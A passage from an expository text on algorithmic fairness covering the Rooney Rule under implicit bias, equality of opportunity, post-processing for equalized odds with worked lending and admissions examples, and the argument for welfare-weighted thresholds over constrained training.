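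### When a reserved place improves the choice

Roemer's argument is about what applicants are owed. Kleinberg and Raghavan (2018), in *Selection Problems in the Presence of Implicit Bias*, make the argument from the institution's interest. They model a committee that picks $k$ finalists for a job from $n$ majority applicants and $\alpha n$ minority applicants, where $\alpha$ is at most 1. Each applicant has a potential, meaning their future performance over a career. The committee judges majority applicants correctly but divides the potential $X_i$ of each minority applicant by a bias factor $\beta > 1$:

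$$\tilde{X}_i = X_i / \beta.$$

The committee then picks the $k$ applicants who look best. The Rooney Rule, which the National Football League adopted in 2002 for hiring head coaches, would require at least one minority finalist. If the list has none, the committee must replace its lowest-ranked finalist with the best minority applicant. This raises the true quality of the list if bias had led the committee to rank a stronger candidate below that finalist, and lowers it otherwise.

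Kleinberg and Raghavan assume that potential follows a power law, $\Pr[Z \ge t] = t^{-(1+\delta)}$, as citation counts roughly do. A small $\delta$ means that a few stars are far better than everyone else. The simplest case is a committee with two finalists to choose and a bias so strong that it ranks every majority applicant above every minority applicant. Let $z^*$ be the expected potential of the best majority applicant. The second best has an expected potential of $\frac{\delta}{1+\delta}z^*$, and the best minority applicant has roughly $\alpha^{1/(1+\delta)}z^*$. The best majority applicant is a finalist either way, so the reserved place raises expected quality exactly when

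$$\alpha^{1/(1+\delta)} > \frac{\delta}{1+\delta}, \quad \text{or equivalently} \quad \alpha > \left(\frac{\delta}{1+\delta}\right)^{1+\delta}.$$

With $\delta = 1$, the threshold is one quarter, so the rule helps if there are more than 25 minority applicants for every 100 majority applicants.

For a finite bias, write $s = \delta/(1+\delta)$ and $c = \alpha\beta^{-(1+\delta)}$. With two finalists and many applicants, the rule raises expected quality exactly when

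$$\alpha^{1-s}\left[1-\left(\frac{c}{1+c}\right)^{s}\left(1+\frac{s}{1+c}\right)\right] > \frac{s}{(1+c)^{1+s}}.$$

The ratio of the left side to the right side grows with $\beta$, so the rule helps only when the bias exceeds a minimum. With $\delta = 1$, this minimum is about 1.85 for groups of equal size and about 2.9 when there are half as many minority applicants as majority ones. These are large biases. In the first case, the committee must undervalue minority applicants by almost half before the rule helps. If the committee is only slightly biased, a minority applicant who misses the list is usually weaker than the finalist they would replace.

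The result depends heavily on the power law. Kleinberg and Raghavan show that when potential has an upper limit and the groups are equal in size, reserving one of two finalist places helps for almost any form of bias, provided there are enough applicants. A committee will rarely know which distribution describes its applicants. If reserving a place helps with $k$ finalists, it also helps with $k+1$.

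All of these results assume that potential has the same distribution in both groups, which is "we're all equal" applied to future performance. Kleinberg and Raghavan defend the assumption by arguing that in many settings the differences between groups seem small compared with the bias. They also show how to estimate $\beta$ from past hires, but the estimate relies on the same assumption, so it counts any shortage of minority hires as bias by the committee. If worse schooling has also lowered the future performance of minority applicants, the method will overstate the bias, and a reserved place will do less good than the formula predicts.

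The model covers a single round of selection. *The Effect of the Rooney Rule on Implicit Bias* (2020) considers repeated rounds, in which a panel may become less biased as it sees how good the candidates it used to overlook are.

### Potential under which conditions?

So far "potential" has meant different things. For Kleinberg and Raghavan it is future performance, which the employer eventually observes, while in the middle view it is what someone would have achieved with a better past, which can never be observed. *On the Moral Justification of Statistical Parity* (Hertweck, Heitz and Loi, 2020) argues that Friedler and colleagues merge these ideas by putting both in the construct space, and it adds a separate space for innate potential. "Life's bias" is whatever leads people with equal potential to develop unequal abilities, and measurement bias is whatever gives people with equal abilities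 unequal records.

In an example from Reuben Binns, women have a worse record of repaying loans than men. Lenders may have been more lenient with men who paid late, which would be measurement bias. Or women may more often be single parents and really find it harder to repay, which would be life's bias. More accurate records would fix the first problem but not the second. Colleges likewise have to ask whether a bad school only lowered an applicant's grades or also left the applicant less prepared.

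Some critics would say that innate potential is not a real quantity. Hertweck and colleagues quote Rawls, who wrote that native endowments "are not fixed natural assets with a constant capacity" and develop only under social conditions. They add that "innate" would have to mean present at conception, since social conditions affect people even before birth. Also, what a person would achieve under equal conditions has no definite value until someone specifies the conditions. One student may do best with close supervision and another when left alone, so either could rank higher under perfectly equal conditions, depending on what those conditions were.

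I think this objection defeats the idea of a single innate ranking of people, but the case for potential can survive without one.

A college can predict what each applicant would achieve with the teaching and support it actually offers, and later results can prove that prediction wrong. Roemer's rule also does not rely on innate ability, but it works by ranking people only against others who grew up in similar conditions.

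Roemer, however, thinks natural talent is arguably a circumstance too, in which case a just policy would compensate people for lacking it rather than reward innate potential. Rawls, by contrast, accepts some inequalities that reflect talent, provided social class does not influence them and the least advantaged benefit. A reviewer of Roemer's book in Times Higher Education objected that counting IQ as a circumstance, if taken literally, would mean marking exams on effort.

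### Who decides which circumstances count

Roemer (2024), in *Epistemological Issues in the Theory of Equality of Opportunity*, says that a planner should take the list of circumstances from the society's own moral views, not from a theory of responsibility. But a society may fail to recognise some of the disadvantages it creates.

The choice of circumstances can matter a great deal. Roemer and the labour economist Julian Betts calculated how the United States would have had to divide school spending in the late 1960s to equalise young men's opportunities to earn. With an average budget of $2,500 per pupil and parental education as the only circumstance, schools would have had to spend $5,360 on each pupil of the least advantaged type and $1,110 on each pupil of the most advantaged. This policy would have barely changed the racial gap, reducing Black men's share of the lowest-paid fifth from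 38.1% to 35.3%. When they added race to the circumstances, the recommended spending per Black pupil rose to $8,840 or $16,260, depending on the parents' education. Compared with equal spending, this second policy would have lowered average wages by 2%, whereas the first would have raised them by 2.6%.

A longer list of circumstances is fairer in principle, since Roemer's method attributes everything left off the list, including luck, to effort. But a longer list also creates more types. Roemer gives an example with five circumstances and 128 types, which works well in a population of a million. A college with 200 applicants would have fewer than two per type on average, too few for ranks within a type to mean much.

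The applicants' age makes the problem worse. Roemer argues that children below some age of consent, perhaps 16, are not responsible for what they do, so everything in their lives until then is a circumstance. If colleges applied this strictly, most of the school record they see would count as circumstance, and each applicant would be the only member of their type, with nobody to rank them against.

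Roemer replies that such examples hold social science to an impossible standard, and that policy only needs to be approximately right. Hardly anyone thinks children are responsible for having poorly educated parents, and his calculations show that even this one circumstance justifies large changes. This is a good reply for a ministry dividing a budget between schools, but a weaker one for a college choosing between two applicants, because an approximation that works on average can be badly wrong about either of them.

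### Whether admission comes too late

Even a college that measured potential perfectly might be unable to develop it. *Relative notions of fairness* points out that the middle view, taken to its logical conclusion, could lead a bank to approve a large loan for someone who can't repay it, because they could have in a more just world. Hertweck and colleagues note that a university place may harm a student if the course is too demanding for their current skills.

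Roemer's answer depends on what is being allocated. He thinks spending on early childhood should aim only at equalising children's achievements, medical schools should consider both opportunity and merit, and the exams that license surgeons should consider merit alone, because patients bear the consequences. He regards it as an empirical question whether admitting many disadvantaged students to medical school would make surgery worse. If it did, he would conclude that medical school was too late to correct the injustice and that society had to start earlier. The chapter suggests a similar distinction for employers, who have more reason to overlook a missing qualification if they can teach it on the job.

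Given these replies, the case for aiming at potential depends on what happens after selection. It is much stronger for a college that offers preparatory courses than for one that admits students without such support. The views also differ on who bears the burden of helping disadvantaged groups. Taxpayers bear it under the broad view, while under the middle view the college does and may pass it on to other applicants, such as the one with 85 who lost a place.

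### "We're all equal" as a moral choice

"We're all equal" can be read as a factual claim or a moral one. Critics often attack the factual claim by pointing to differences between groups in test scores or later results. Friedler and colleagues anticipate this objection by offering the moral reading, in which the groups may differ but the college should treat them as if they were equal, because the differences come from things outside people's control, such as the quality of the local school. A gap in test scores therefore doesn't refute the moral reading. The mathematics is the same on both readings.

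However, the two readings justify different expectations about performance. If the groups have equal potential for future performance, equal selection rates may lead the college to admit people who perform better, as in Kleinberg and Raghavan's model. A college that merely decides to treat the groups as equal has no reason to expect this improvement, and must accept that some of the people it admits may do worse.

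The moral reading also needs an account of which differences to disregard. Hertweck and colleagues consider a rule that equalises selection rates exactly when groups have equal innate potential and either the records are biased or injustice has made their abilities unequal. They reject it with two imagined cases. In the first, discrimination forces mothers in one group to live near polluting factories, so their unborn children more often develop a severe disorder. The treatment causes migraines. With a perfect test, doctors would treat that group more often. Although injustice caused this gap, equalising the rates would help nobody, because it would mean leaving a sick child untreated or giving a healthy one migraines.

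In the second case, rescue drones respond to a flood. They save more lives in a dense city than in its suburbs, and one group mostly lives in the city. If the operators only maximise lives saved, people in that group might be ten times as likely to be rescued as everyone else. Hertweck and colleagues think fairness calls for more equal chances here, even if no injustice led people to live where they do, though they admit this example is less conclusive. They infer that knowing the cause of a gap is not enough to decide whether to equalise selection rates, and that one must also ask whom the decisions help and harm.

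College admission is not quite like either case. Most applicants want a place, so equal rates do benefit somebody, which was not true of the treatment. But the value of a place depends partly on how well prepared the student is, whereas the value of rescue from a flood does not. *Relative notions of fairness* cites Roemer, who describes the remaining disagreement as being about "when the competition starts". The applicant with 85 may think it started years ago and that the higher score was fairly won. A college that treats the groups as equal for moral reasons has to defend its different answer, because it cannot reply that the applicant with 76 will do better.

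## The case for constraining decisions after training

A college that wants to select on potential has to find a new measure or defend a moral assumption about its applicants. Many organisations can do neither, but they have a finished score, often from a vendor, and records of past applicants' outcomes, and they have to decide about the next applicants now. The post-hoc method that Hardt and colleagues developed in 2016 suits them because it needs only the score, group and recorded outcome of each past case.

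### Finding a point that every group can reach

Suppose a lender approves everyone whose score is above some threshold. If it lowers the threshold, it approves more people who would repay, which raises the true positive rate, and more who would default, which raises the false positive rate. The ROC curve plots the true positive rate (vertical axis) against the false positive rate (horizontal axis) for every possible threshold. It runs from (0, 0), where the lender approves nobody, to (1, 1), where it approves everybody. The better the score separates repayers from defaulters, the closer the curve comes to the top left corner.

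Each group has its own curve. Equalized odds requires both rates to match across groups, so all groups have to be at the same point, but the curves may meet only at the two ends or at an unprofitable point. Hardt and colleagues address this by letting the lender randomise. If the lender applies a strict threshold to a random 75% of a group and a lenient one to the other 25%, the group's rates fall a quarter of the way along the straight line from the strict threshold's point to the lenient threshold's point. Mixing thresholds this way lets the lender reach every point between the diagonal and the group's curve, with any dents in the curve filled in by straight lines. The lender can't reach points above that because doing so would require information that the score doesn't contain.

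Write $D_a$ for the region that group $a$ can reach. A common point satisfies equalized odds if it lies in every group's region, and the lender picks the cheapest such point:

$$\min_{(u,v)} \; c_{FP}\, p_0\, u + c_{FN}\, p_1\, (1-v) \quad \text{subject to } (u,v) \in D_a \text{ for every group } a.$$

Here $u$ is the false positive rate, $v$ is the true positive rate, and $p_0$ and $p_1$ are the shares of defaulters and repayers among all applicants. The two $c$'s are the costs of making a bad loan and of refusing a good borrower.

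When the score takes only a few values, this is a linear programme, which standard software solves quickly. The unknowns are the probabilities of approval for each combination of group and score. Both error rates are weighted sums of those probabilities, so the total loss is too. With two groups and a yes-or-no prediction, there are four unknowns. For finely graded scores, Hardt and colleagues use a simple numerical search instead.

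Equal true positive rates are easier to achieve because the groups only need to be at the same height on the ROC plot. Each group can stay on its own curve, and one fixed threshold per group is enough if the score is fine-grained.

### A small case with three score bands

In this invented example, a lender has records of 200 people from each group, half of whom repaid. Lending to someone who won't repay costs as much as refusing someone who would.

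| Score | A, repaid | A, defaulted | B, repaid | B, defaulted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 60 | 20 | 40 | 20 |
| Medium | 30 | 15 | 30 | 20 |
| Low | 10 | 65 | 30 | 60 |

With no constraint, the lender does best by approving everyone with a high or medium score. In group A it approves 90 repayers and 35 defaulters and makes 45 errors. In group B it approves 70 repayers and 40 defaulters and makes 70 errors, for a total of 115 across both groups.

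Now the lender adopts equalized odds. B's curve is below A's everywhere, so the region both groups can reach is B's region. The point there with the fewest errors is B's current one, where the lender approves 40% of defaulters and 70% of repayers. The lender therefore has to change A's approvals to match these rates. It can approve every A applicant with a high score and a random quarter of the rest, which gives 60 + 10 = 70 repayers and 20 + 20 = 40 defaulters. Total errors rise to 140.

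Requiring equal true positive rates leads to fewer errors. The lender can approve A's high scorers and a random third of A's medium scorers, which gives 70 repayers and 25 defaulters, for a total of 125 errors. With a finer score, it could choose the best medium scorers instead of choosing at random.

Nobody in B gets an extra loan under either rule. For equalized odds, this always happens when the groups repay at the same rate and one group's curve is lower throughout, because the best common point is then the lower group's own best point. If repayment rates differ, the common point is usually elsewhere and some people in B can gain. Requiring equal true positive rates would also usually help B a little if the score were finer.

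### What each constraint cost a lender

Hardt and colleagues tried the method on American credit scores from 2003. The data covered 301,536 people in four groups: Asian, Black, Hispanic and non-Hispanic white. Scores ran from 300 to 850, and a person counted as defaulting if they fell at least 90 days behind on any account in the next 18 to 24 months. The researchers used only summary data on the distribution of scores in each group, the default rate at each score, and the size of each group.

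"Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning" considers a hypothetical lender that breaks even on people with an 82% chance of not defaulting, which corresponds to a common cut-off for prime loans. A bad loan therefore costs the lender 82/18, or about 4.6, times as much as turning away a good borrower. The paper calculates how much of the maximum profit the lender would keep under different rules.

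| Decision rule | Profit kept |
|---|---|
| Most profitable threshold for each group | 100% |
| One threshold for everyone | 99.3% |
| Equal true positive rates | 92.8% |
| Equalized odds | 80.2% |
| Demographic parity | 69.8% |

Ignoring race cost the lender almost no profit, but it left Black people who would not have defaulted much less likely to qualify than white or Asian people who would not have defaulted. Demographic parity reversed this imbalance and reduced profit by more than four times as much as requiring equal true positive rates did. Equalized odds, which requires equal true positive and false positive rates, was expensive because the score predicted default best for white people, and the lender could not use that extra accuracy. To match both rates, it had to decide no more accurately for any group than it could for the group whose defaults the score predicted worst.

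Hardt and colleagues see an advantage in that expense. A lender that only maximises profit may not bother to improve its predictions for a small group, whose members are then refused loans because the lender knows too little about them. The constraint shifts the burden to the lender, which loses money but can recover it by collecting better information.

The percentages describe an imaginary lender and depend on which outcome is measured. At the prime cut-off, 18% of people default on some account, but only about 2% of new loans go bad. Hardt and colleagues chose the broader measure because it showed the differences between the criteria more clearly. The ranking of the rules therefore probably carries over to real lending better than the size of the gaps between them.

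### Fixing a model that nobody can retrain

Adjusting a finished model's decisions is usually called post-processing, and *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) describes it as ideal for proprietary systems and for old ones already in use. An organisation that uses it doesn't need the original training data, and Hardt and colleagues point out that the method can even run on summaries with noise added to protect individual privacy. The method produces a short list of thresholds and probabilities, which an auditor can compare with the actual decisions without understanding the model.

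An organisation can also change its mind cheaply. Cruz and Hardt (2023), in *Unprocessing Seven Years of Algorithmic Fairness*, extended the linear programme so that the groups' rates only have to be within some distance $r$ of each other:

$$|u_a - u_b| \le r \quad \text{and} \quad |v_a - v_b| \le r \quad \text{for all groups } a, b.$$

Setting $r$ to zero gives exact equalized odds, and a larger $r$ trades some equality for accuracy. To change $r$, the organisation solves a small problem again without changing the model. This advantage has shrunk because some in-training methods now allow a similar adjustment. *Fair Classification with Efficient and Post-hoc Controllable Fairness-Accuracy Trade-off* (2026) lists one, YOTO, and proposes another.

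Colleges often buy software that predicts which students will drop out, so that advisers can contact them early. In *Fairness Theatre*, McConvey, Zhai and colleagues (2026) simulated this situation with 168,550 student records from an Ontario college. They built a model, treated it as a vendor's product they could not change, and tried six post-hoc methods on it. The methods moved errors from one group to another without consistently reducing the disparities. Two of them favoured groups that were already doing well, because the researchers' implementations used group size to decide which groups were disadvantaged.

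That last fault came from the implementations, not from post-processing itself. But a college that sees only the outputs would have trouble noticing it, especially if the fairness measures on its dashboard were improving. McConvey and colleagues studied one college and only simulated the vendor's restrictions, so their results are better evidence of what can go wrong than of how often it does.

### Seven years of rivals

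Cruz and Hardt argue that earlier comparisons were often unfair to post-processing. Many researchers had assumed that such a simple method had to be inferior, and hundreds of papers claimed to improve on it. In these comparisons, researchers usually made post-processing equalise error rates exactly but let competing methods leave a gap, which gave those methods more room to be accurate. The competing methods also often started from a better model, so their higher accuracy may have had nothing to do with how they handled fairness.

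To separate these effects, Cruz and Hardt took each finished model, including those trained under a constraint, and chose the group thresholds that made it as accurate as possible with no constraint. This step, which they call "unprocessing", shows how good the underlying scores are. They then picked the model with the most accurate scores, post-processed it at every value of $r$, and compared the results with all the other models on held-out data.

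The experiment combined four standard learning algorithms with five fairness methods that act on the training data or during training. Counting the algorithms on their own, this gave 20 variants, each trained with 50 random settings per dataset. Five datasets came from the US Census Bureau's American Community Survey, with between 0.6 and 2.3 million rows each and tasks such as predicting income or health insurance coverage. A sixth came from a survey of medical spending. The experiment covered 11 tasks and more than 11,000 models. On every task, post-processing the single most accurate model matched or beat everything else at every size of gap, within the margin of error.

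In three of the five census datasets, however, the most accurate scores came from a model trained with a fairness method. Those methods improved the scores but did not provide a better way of satisfying the constraint. Extra computing time may be one reason for the improvement, since the reductions method of Agarwal and colleagues took about ten times as long to train as the plain model.

Cruz and Hardt tested only tabular data, not images or text. Standard algorithms probably come close to the best possible predictions on the tables they used. Their method also had access to each person's group for every decision, which many in-training methods don't need.

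Later results mostly favour post-processing, though not all do. *Cauchy-Schwarz Fairness Regularizer* (2025) compares post-processing with a new training penalty on Adult, a widely used census dataset. With nearly the same gap in error rates, the penalty reached 83.31% accuracy and post-processing 80.25%. Three percentage points would matter to most users, but the comparison favours the penalty only if both methods began with equally good scores, which unprocessing is meant to check.

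*Where to Intervene?* (Angelozzi and Arcolezi, 2026) compared fairness methods on artificial data that imitate real records while limiting what anyone can learn about a real individual. Two post-processing methods, including one from Hardt and colleagues, tended to offer the best balance of fairness and accuracy. In-training methods stayed accurate but did less to narrow the gaps between groups.

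The timing of the constraint may also matter less than people think. *General Post-Processing Framework for Fairness Adjustment of Machine Learning Models* (2025) applied training-time techniques to finished models and matched the original results almost exactly. Combining a training constraint with a later correction seems to add little. In *Demystifying the Optimal Fair Classifier in Multi-Class Classification* (2026), models that used both generally performed between the two methods used separately.

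When the data is tabular and group membership is available, anyone who wants to retrain a model just to equalise its error rates should have to show what the extra work achieves.

Careless use can still make the result worse. In *When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm*, Narla (2026) ran a popular software version of the method on eight prediction tasks, with demographic parity as one of the constraints. It narrowed the gap in selection rates in 9 of the 14 cases where that gap began above 20 percentage points. It widened the gap slightly in 3 of the 4 cases where it began below 5 points.

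Narla traced the five failures among the large gaps to ordinary measurement mistakes. Four came from tiny groups. One test set contained seven Asian defendants and one Native American defendant, so a few predictions could determine the whole gap. The fifth came from choosing thresholds on the records used to train the model. The model had memorised those records, so its scores for them didn't reliably predict its scores for new people. When Narla chose the thresholds on separate records, the gap fell from 23.5 points to 0.7 instead of rising to 36.3.

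### When the score has lost the useful information

In *Learning Non-Discriminatory Predictors*, Woodworth, Gunasekar and colleagues (2017) constructed cases where post-processing fails badly. Suppose half of all applicants repay, and 90% of repayers belong to group 1 while 90% of defaulters belong to group 0. A second feature, such as payment history, matches repayment 80% of the time in each group. A model that gives yes-or-no answers and maximises accuracy will use group alone, because group is more reliable when the two features disagree. It approves all of group 1 and none of group 0, and is right 90% of the time.

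Because this model makes the same prediction for everyone in a group, post-processing can equalise error rates only by approving everybody with the same probability, and those decisions are right half the time. A model trained under the constraint would use payment history instead, be right 80% of the time and satisfy equalized odds exactly.

The failure disappears if the model outputs probabilities. In group 1, people with a good payment history have a 97% chance of repaying and the others 69%. In group 0 the figures are 31% and 3%. A threshold of 80% for group 1 and 20% for group 0 approves exactly the people with good histories, so post-processing gives the same rule as constrained training. Hardt and colleagues' optimality result covers scores like this one, and they also proved that a slightly worse score does limited harm. If no error has a loss greater than 1, the expected loss is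 at most $2\sqrt{2}\,d$ above the best achievable, where $d$ is the largest difference between the error rates of the actual and ideal scores at any threshold, in any group. In practice, nobody can calculate $d$ because the ideal score is unknown.

Woodworth and colleagues reply that if the developers restrict the model to a single feature, perhaps to keep it simple, training will again select group membership. The model's probabilities then contain no information about payment history, so post-processing fails as before. They conclude that training has to take fairness into account, but their own procedure still ends with a post-hoc correction. It trains a model under an approximate constraint on half of the data, then uses the other half to remove some of the remaining gap.

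Cruz and Hardt reply that such counterexamples don't seem to arise in the real data they studied. Their reply is persuasive for flexible models trained on tabular data with many informative features, but less so for a vendor's score that uses five features or comes only as "approve" or "refuse". An organisation buying a score should at least ask for the probabilities.

Constrained training usually can't limit the gap in selection rates directly, because the gap changes in jumps as people cross the threshold and most training algorithms need a smooth quantity to minimise. Developers therefore substitute a smooth approximation. *Fair Supervised Learning Through Constraints on Smooth Nonconvex Unfairness-Measure Surrogates* (Khatti, Robinson and Curtis, 2025) shows that some common approximations can be small while the true gap is large, and proposes strictly limiting a closer approximation.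 Post-processing avoids this problem by using the actual rates in the data, although those rates will differ somewhat among new applicants.

### Group labels and coin flips

Hardt and colleagues' method needs each applicant's group at the time of the decision, and so do other post-processing methods. *Controlled Model Debiasing through Minimal and Interpretable Updates* (2025) lists 16 post-processing methods, 11 of which need it.

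In *Post-processing fairness with minimal changes*, Di Gennaro, Laugel and colleagues (2024) train a small neural network to rescale the original model's scores, while a second network is trained to predict each person's race from the rescaled scores. The first network learns to make race hard to predict without changing the scores more than necessary. The method needs race during training but not afterwards. On two standard datasets, it did about as well as or better than another method that doesn't use race at the time of decision, but worse than the best method that does. It also needs each applicant's features, so an organisation with only scores and summary statistics couldn't use it.

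Even an organisation that has group labels may hesitate to use them to set a separate threshold for each group. Weerts, Royakkers and Pechenizkiy (2022) object in *Are There Exceptions to Goodhart’s Law?* that separate thresholds hold people to different standards according to their group. If the score is an accurate probability, a threshold expresses how bad one kind of error is compared with the other, so different thresholds mean weighing the same mistake differently depending on a person's group.

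They find randomisation even harder to defend, because the lender could not give a refused applicant any reason why someone with the same score got a loan. Weerts and colleagues add that this makes it difficult to hold anyone accountable, and that people are less willing to accept random decisions as the stakes rise.

Equal true positive rates usually don't require randomisation, and Cruz and Hardt give an example in which allowing a gap of 5 percentage points removes the need for it under equalized odds. In *Preoperative prediction model for risk of readmission after total joint replacement surgery*, a hospital team took the cruder approach of replacing each pair of thresholds with its weighted average, so that a patient would always get the same prediction. This also gives up the guarantee of equal error rates, because the error rates at the average threshold generally aren't the average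 of the error rates at the two original thresholds.

Weerts and colleagues also raise what philosophers call the levelling-down objection. Equalized odds makes predictions worse for the better-served group when the other group's curve is lower throughout. In the small case, the lender turned away 20 more good borrowers from A, and B gained nothing. In a screening programme for a treatable disease, the same rule could mean missing cases in one group without finding any more in the other. Hardt and colleagues' argument about incentives partly answers this objection, but only if the organisation can improve its predictions. A college that bought its model from a vendor may be unable to, so the loss could be permanent.

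### Error rates depend on the recorded outcome

Hardt and colleagues illustrate a limit of their method with two imaginary lenders. One uses a score that combines financial activity with the language an applicant speaks at home, which is informative only because it reveals the applicant's race. The other uses a score based on wealth, which directly determines the chance of repayment and happens to differ by race. Many people would call the language-based score racial profiling and be less troubled by the wealth-based one. Yet the two cases can produce exactly the same statistics for score, group and outcome, so no test that uses only those three facts can tell them apart. This includes Hardt and colleagues' method, which is easy to use because it needs so little data.

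For this reason, they say that satisfying or violating a fairness criterion doesn't prove whether a system is fair. They also warn that measurements of the target may be unreliable or biased. They recommend post-processing only when investing in better features and more data is no longer an option.

That warning applies to the college with 80 places. Its model already satisfies equalized odds on the grade records, so the method would not change any decisions about the 20 able applicants whom those records miss.

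## The case for leaving the prediction alone and changing the thresholds

Post-processing leaves a finished model alone and picks a threshold for each group so that the groups' error rates match. *Algorithmic Fairness* (Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues, 2018) also favors changing the thresholds and leaving the model alone, but argues that the thresholds should reflect how much the decision-maker values good outcomes in each group. It states, "A preference for fairness should not change the choice of estimator." An estimator is a procedure for turning data into predictions. If one college strongly wants more students from poor schools and another is indifferent, both should train the same model and then set their own thresholds.

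Their reason is that a college concerned about disadvantaged applicants needs to know which of them will do well at least as much as an indifferent college does. If it makes the model less accurate for the sake of fairness, it loses some of that knowledge.

### How a weight becomes a threshold

In *An Economic Approach to Regulating Algorithms*, Rambachan, Kleinberg and colleagues (2020) turned this reasoning into a theorem. They imagine a planner who builds the model and decides whom to admit to a programme. Each applicant has a group $g$, which is 1 for the disadvantaged group and 0 for everyone else, and other characteristics $w$. The planner cares about an outcome of interest $Y^*$, such as productivity at work, but the records contain only a measured outcome $\tilde{Y}$, such as performance reviews.

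Write $\theta^*(g,w)$ for the average of $Y^*$ among applicants in group $g$ with characteristics $w$, $P(g,w)$ for their share of all applicants, and $t(g,w)$ for the chance that the planner admits them. The programme has room for a fraction $C$ of the applicants. The planner wants to solve

$$\max_t \sum_{g,w} \psi_g\,\theta^*(g,w)\,t(g,w)\,P(g,w) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \sum_{g,w} t(g,w)\,P(g,w) \le C.$$

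The welfare weight $\psi_g$ is the value the planner puts on a good outcome in group $g$. A planner who sets $\psi_1$ above $\psi_0$ will accept a somewhat lower total if more of it goes to the disadvantaged group.

Proposition 1 gives the best rule. The planner multiplies each applicant's predicted outcome by the weight of their group, ranks everyone by the result, and admits people from the top until the places run out. No other rule can do better, because if the planner had admitted somebody with a lower weighted value than somebody left out, exchanging the two would raise the total. Call the weighted value at which the places run out $\tau(C)$. Dividing by the weight gives a separate threshold for each group:

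$$\text{admit if} \quad \mathbb{E}\big[\theta^*(g,w) \mid D_N\big] > \frac{\tau(C)}{\psi_g}.$$

Here $D_N$ is the $N$ past cases in the training data. Any places left over go to applicants exactly at the threshold. The left side is the prediction, and the weight on fairness appears only on the right. Increasing that weight therefore lowers the disadvantaged group's threshold without changing the prediction.

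Suppose a college has four places and eight applicants, and wants students who will graduate. Their predicted chances of graduating are 90%, 80%, 70% and 60% in group A and 75%, 65%, 50% and 40% in group B. With equal weights, the college admits three applicants from A and one from B. If it instead values a graduate from B as much as 1.25 graduates from A, the weighted values in B become 93.75, 81.25, 62.5 and 50, so the applicant with 65% overtakes two applicants from A. The last place goes to the A applicant with 80%, so the threshold is 80% in A and 80/1.25 = 64% in B.

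A third college uses the same weight of 1.25, but its model cannot distinguish between B's applicants and predicts the group's average, 57.5%, for each of them. Their weighted value of 71.9 still ranks them above the A applicant with 70%, so the college admits two of them at random.

| College | Admitted from A | Admitted from B | Expected graduates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal weights | 90%, 80%, 70% | 75% | 3.15 |
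| Weight of 1.25 on B | 90%, 80% | 75%, 65% | 3.10 |
| Same weight, poor model for B | 90%, 80% | two at random | 2.85 |

The last two colleges admit equal numbers from B. Using the poor model results in 0.25 fewer graduates, and the whole loss falls on B.

The 2018 paper used a slightly different notion of fairness, in which the college values both the number of disadvantaged students it admits and how well all its admitted students perform. In the simplest case, this adds a fixed bonus to each disadvantaged applicant's score instead of multiplying it. A bonus helps an applicant with almost no chance of graduating much more than a multiplier does. Neither changes the order of applicants within a group, so both lead to the same conclusion about the model.

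### Learning from records that everyone knows to be biased

Proposition 2 shows that a fair-minded planner should discard biased records only under a very strict condition. Let $\tilde\eta$ describe how the measured outcome is distributed among each kind of applicant, and $\eta^*$ how the outcome of interest is distributed. The planner learns nothing from the records if and only if $\tilde\eta$ and $\eta^*$ are independent under her initial beliefs, meaning that knowing one would tell her nothing about the other. Performance reviews that are harsh on women can still show which women work best. Even a measure that goes down when productivity goes up would be useful, since the planner could treat low values as a sign of high productivity.

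Proposition 3 is about how she should use such records. If there are enough past cases, she can train any model that predicts the measured outcome accurately and afterwards translate its predictions into beliefs about the outcome of interest. In symbols,

$$d_{TV}\big(\pi(\eta^* \mid D_N),\; \pi(\eta^* \mid \hat f_N)\big) \to 0 \quad \text{as } N \to \infty,$$

where $\hat f_N$ is the trained model, $\pi$ stands for the planner's beliefs, and $d_{TV}$ is the largest difference between the probabilities that two sets of beliefs assign to the same event. The beliefs she would reach by studying every case herself become indistinguishable from those she gets by plugging in the model.

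Rambachan and colleagues call the combined result "equity irrelevance". The planner should train the most accurate model she can, using group membership as an input and imposing no fairness constraint. She should then correct for known bias in the records, and only after that apply her weights.

The result assumes that the past cases are a random sample of the people now under consideration. Lenders and judges rarely have such a sample, because lenders see repayments only from people who got loans, and judges see missed court dates only from defendants who were released. It is hard to say in general which way this distorts a model. Rambachan, Kleinberg and colleagues point out in *An Economic Perspective on Algorithmic Fairness* (2020) that if judges hold Black defendants to a stricter standard, the Black defendants they release will be lower-risk than the white defendants they release. A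 model trained on released defendants could then favour the group that the judges treated worse.

### The admissions study

The 2018 paper tested its claim on data from real students, and Kleinberg and colleagues describe the test more fully in *Discrimination in the Age of Algorithms*. The data come from a US government survey that followed a national sample of pupils from eighth grade in 1988 until 2000. The researchers kept 4,274 white and 469 Black students who had attended a four-year college. They trained models to predict which students would have a college grade average below 2.75 on a four-point scale, using high school grades, courses, test scores and activities.

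They compared three simple linear models. The first did not use race. For the second, they used race to adjust inputs such as high school grades and test scores in advance, so that each had the same average for Black and white students. The third included race as an ordinary input. For each model, they ranked Black and white students on separate lists and simulated a college that admits half of all students. By admitting more students from the Black list and fewer from the white list, they traced how the share of admitted students with low grades changed as the Black share of the class rose.

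With the share of admitted students who had low grades held at 14%, the class was 7% Black under the race-blind model, 11% with the adjusted inputs and 19% under the race-aware model. Black students made up about 10% of the sample. The race-aware model produced a class with more Black students at every level of academic performance, so a college that cared only about grades should have preferred it too.

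The researchers explain the gain by showing that high school records predict college grades differently for Black and white students. The race-blind model has to treat the relationship as the same for both groups, and most of its data come from white students. It placed some Black students among the riskiest fifth of applicants whom the race-aware model correctly placed in the safest tenth. Kleinberg and colleagues illustrate the mechanism with a firm whose managers rate men honestly and give every woman the lowest possible score. A model without data on gender will use the ratings for everybody and underrate women's future sales, while a model with that data can learn to ignore the ratings for women.

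The direction of this result is more trustworthy than its size. Half of the sample is about 2,370 students, and 19% of that would be about 450, or nearly every Black student in the data. If the college admits almost all of them, the model's ranking of them hardly matters, yet better ranking is supposed to explain the gain. The students also attended different colleges, where the same grade average may have meant different things.

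The firm in the illustration had biased ratings among its model's inputs, but it trained the model to predict accurate sales figures. If the model had been trained to predict the ratings, knowing who was a woman would only have helped it reproduce the managers' prejudice. The admissions study likewise treats college grades as the outcome of interest, so it provides no evidence about students whose grades understate what they could do.

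### Why equal error rates make a poor goal

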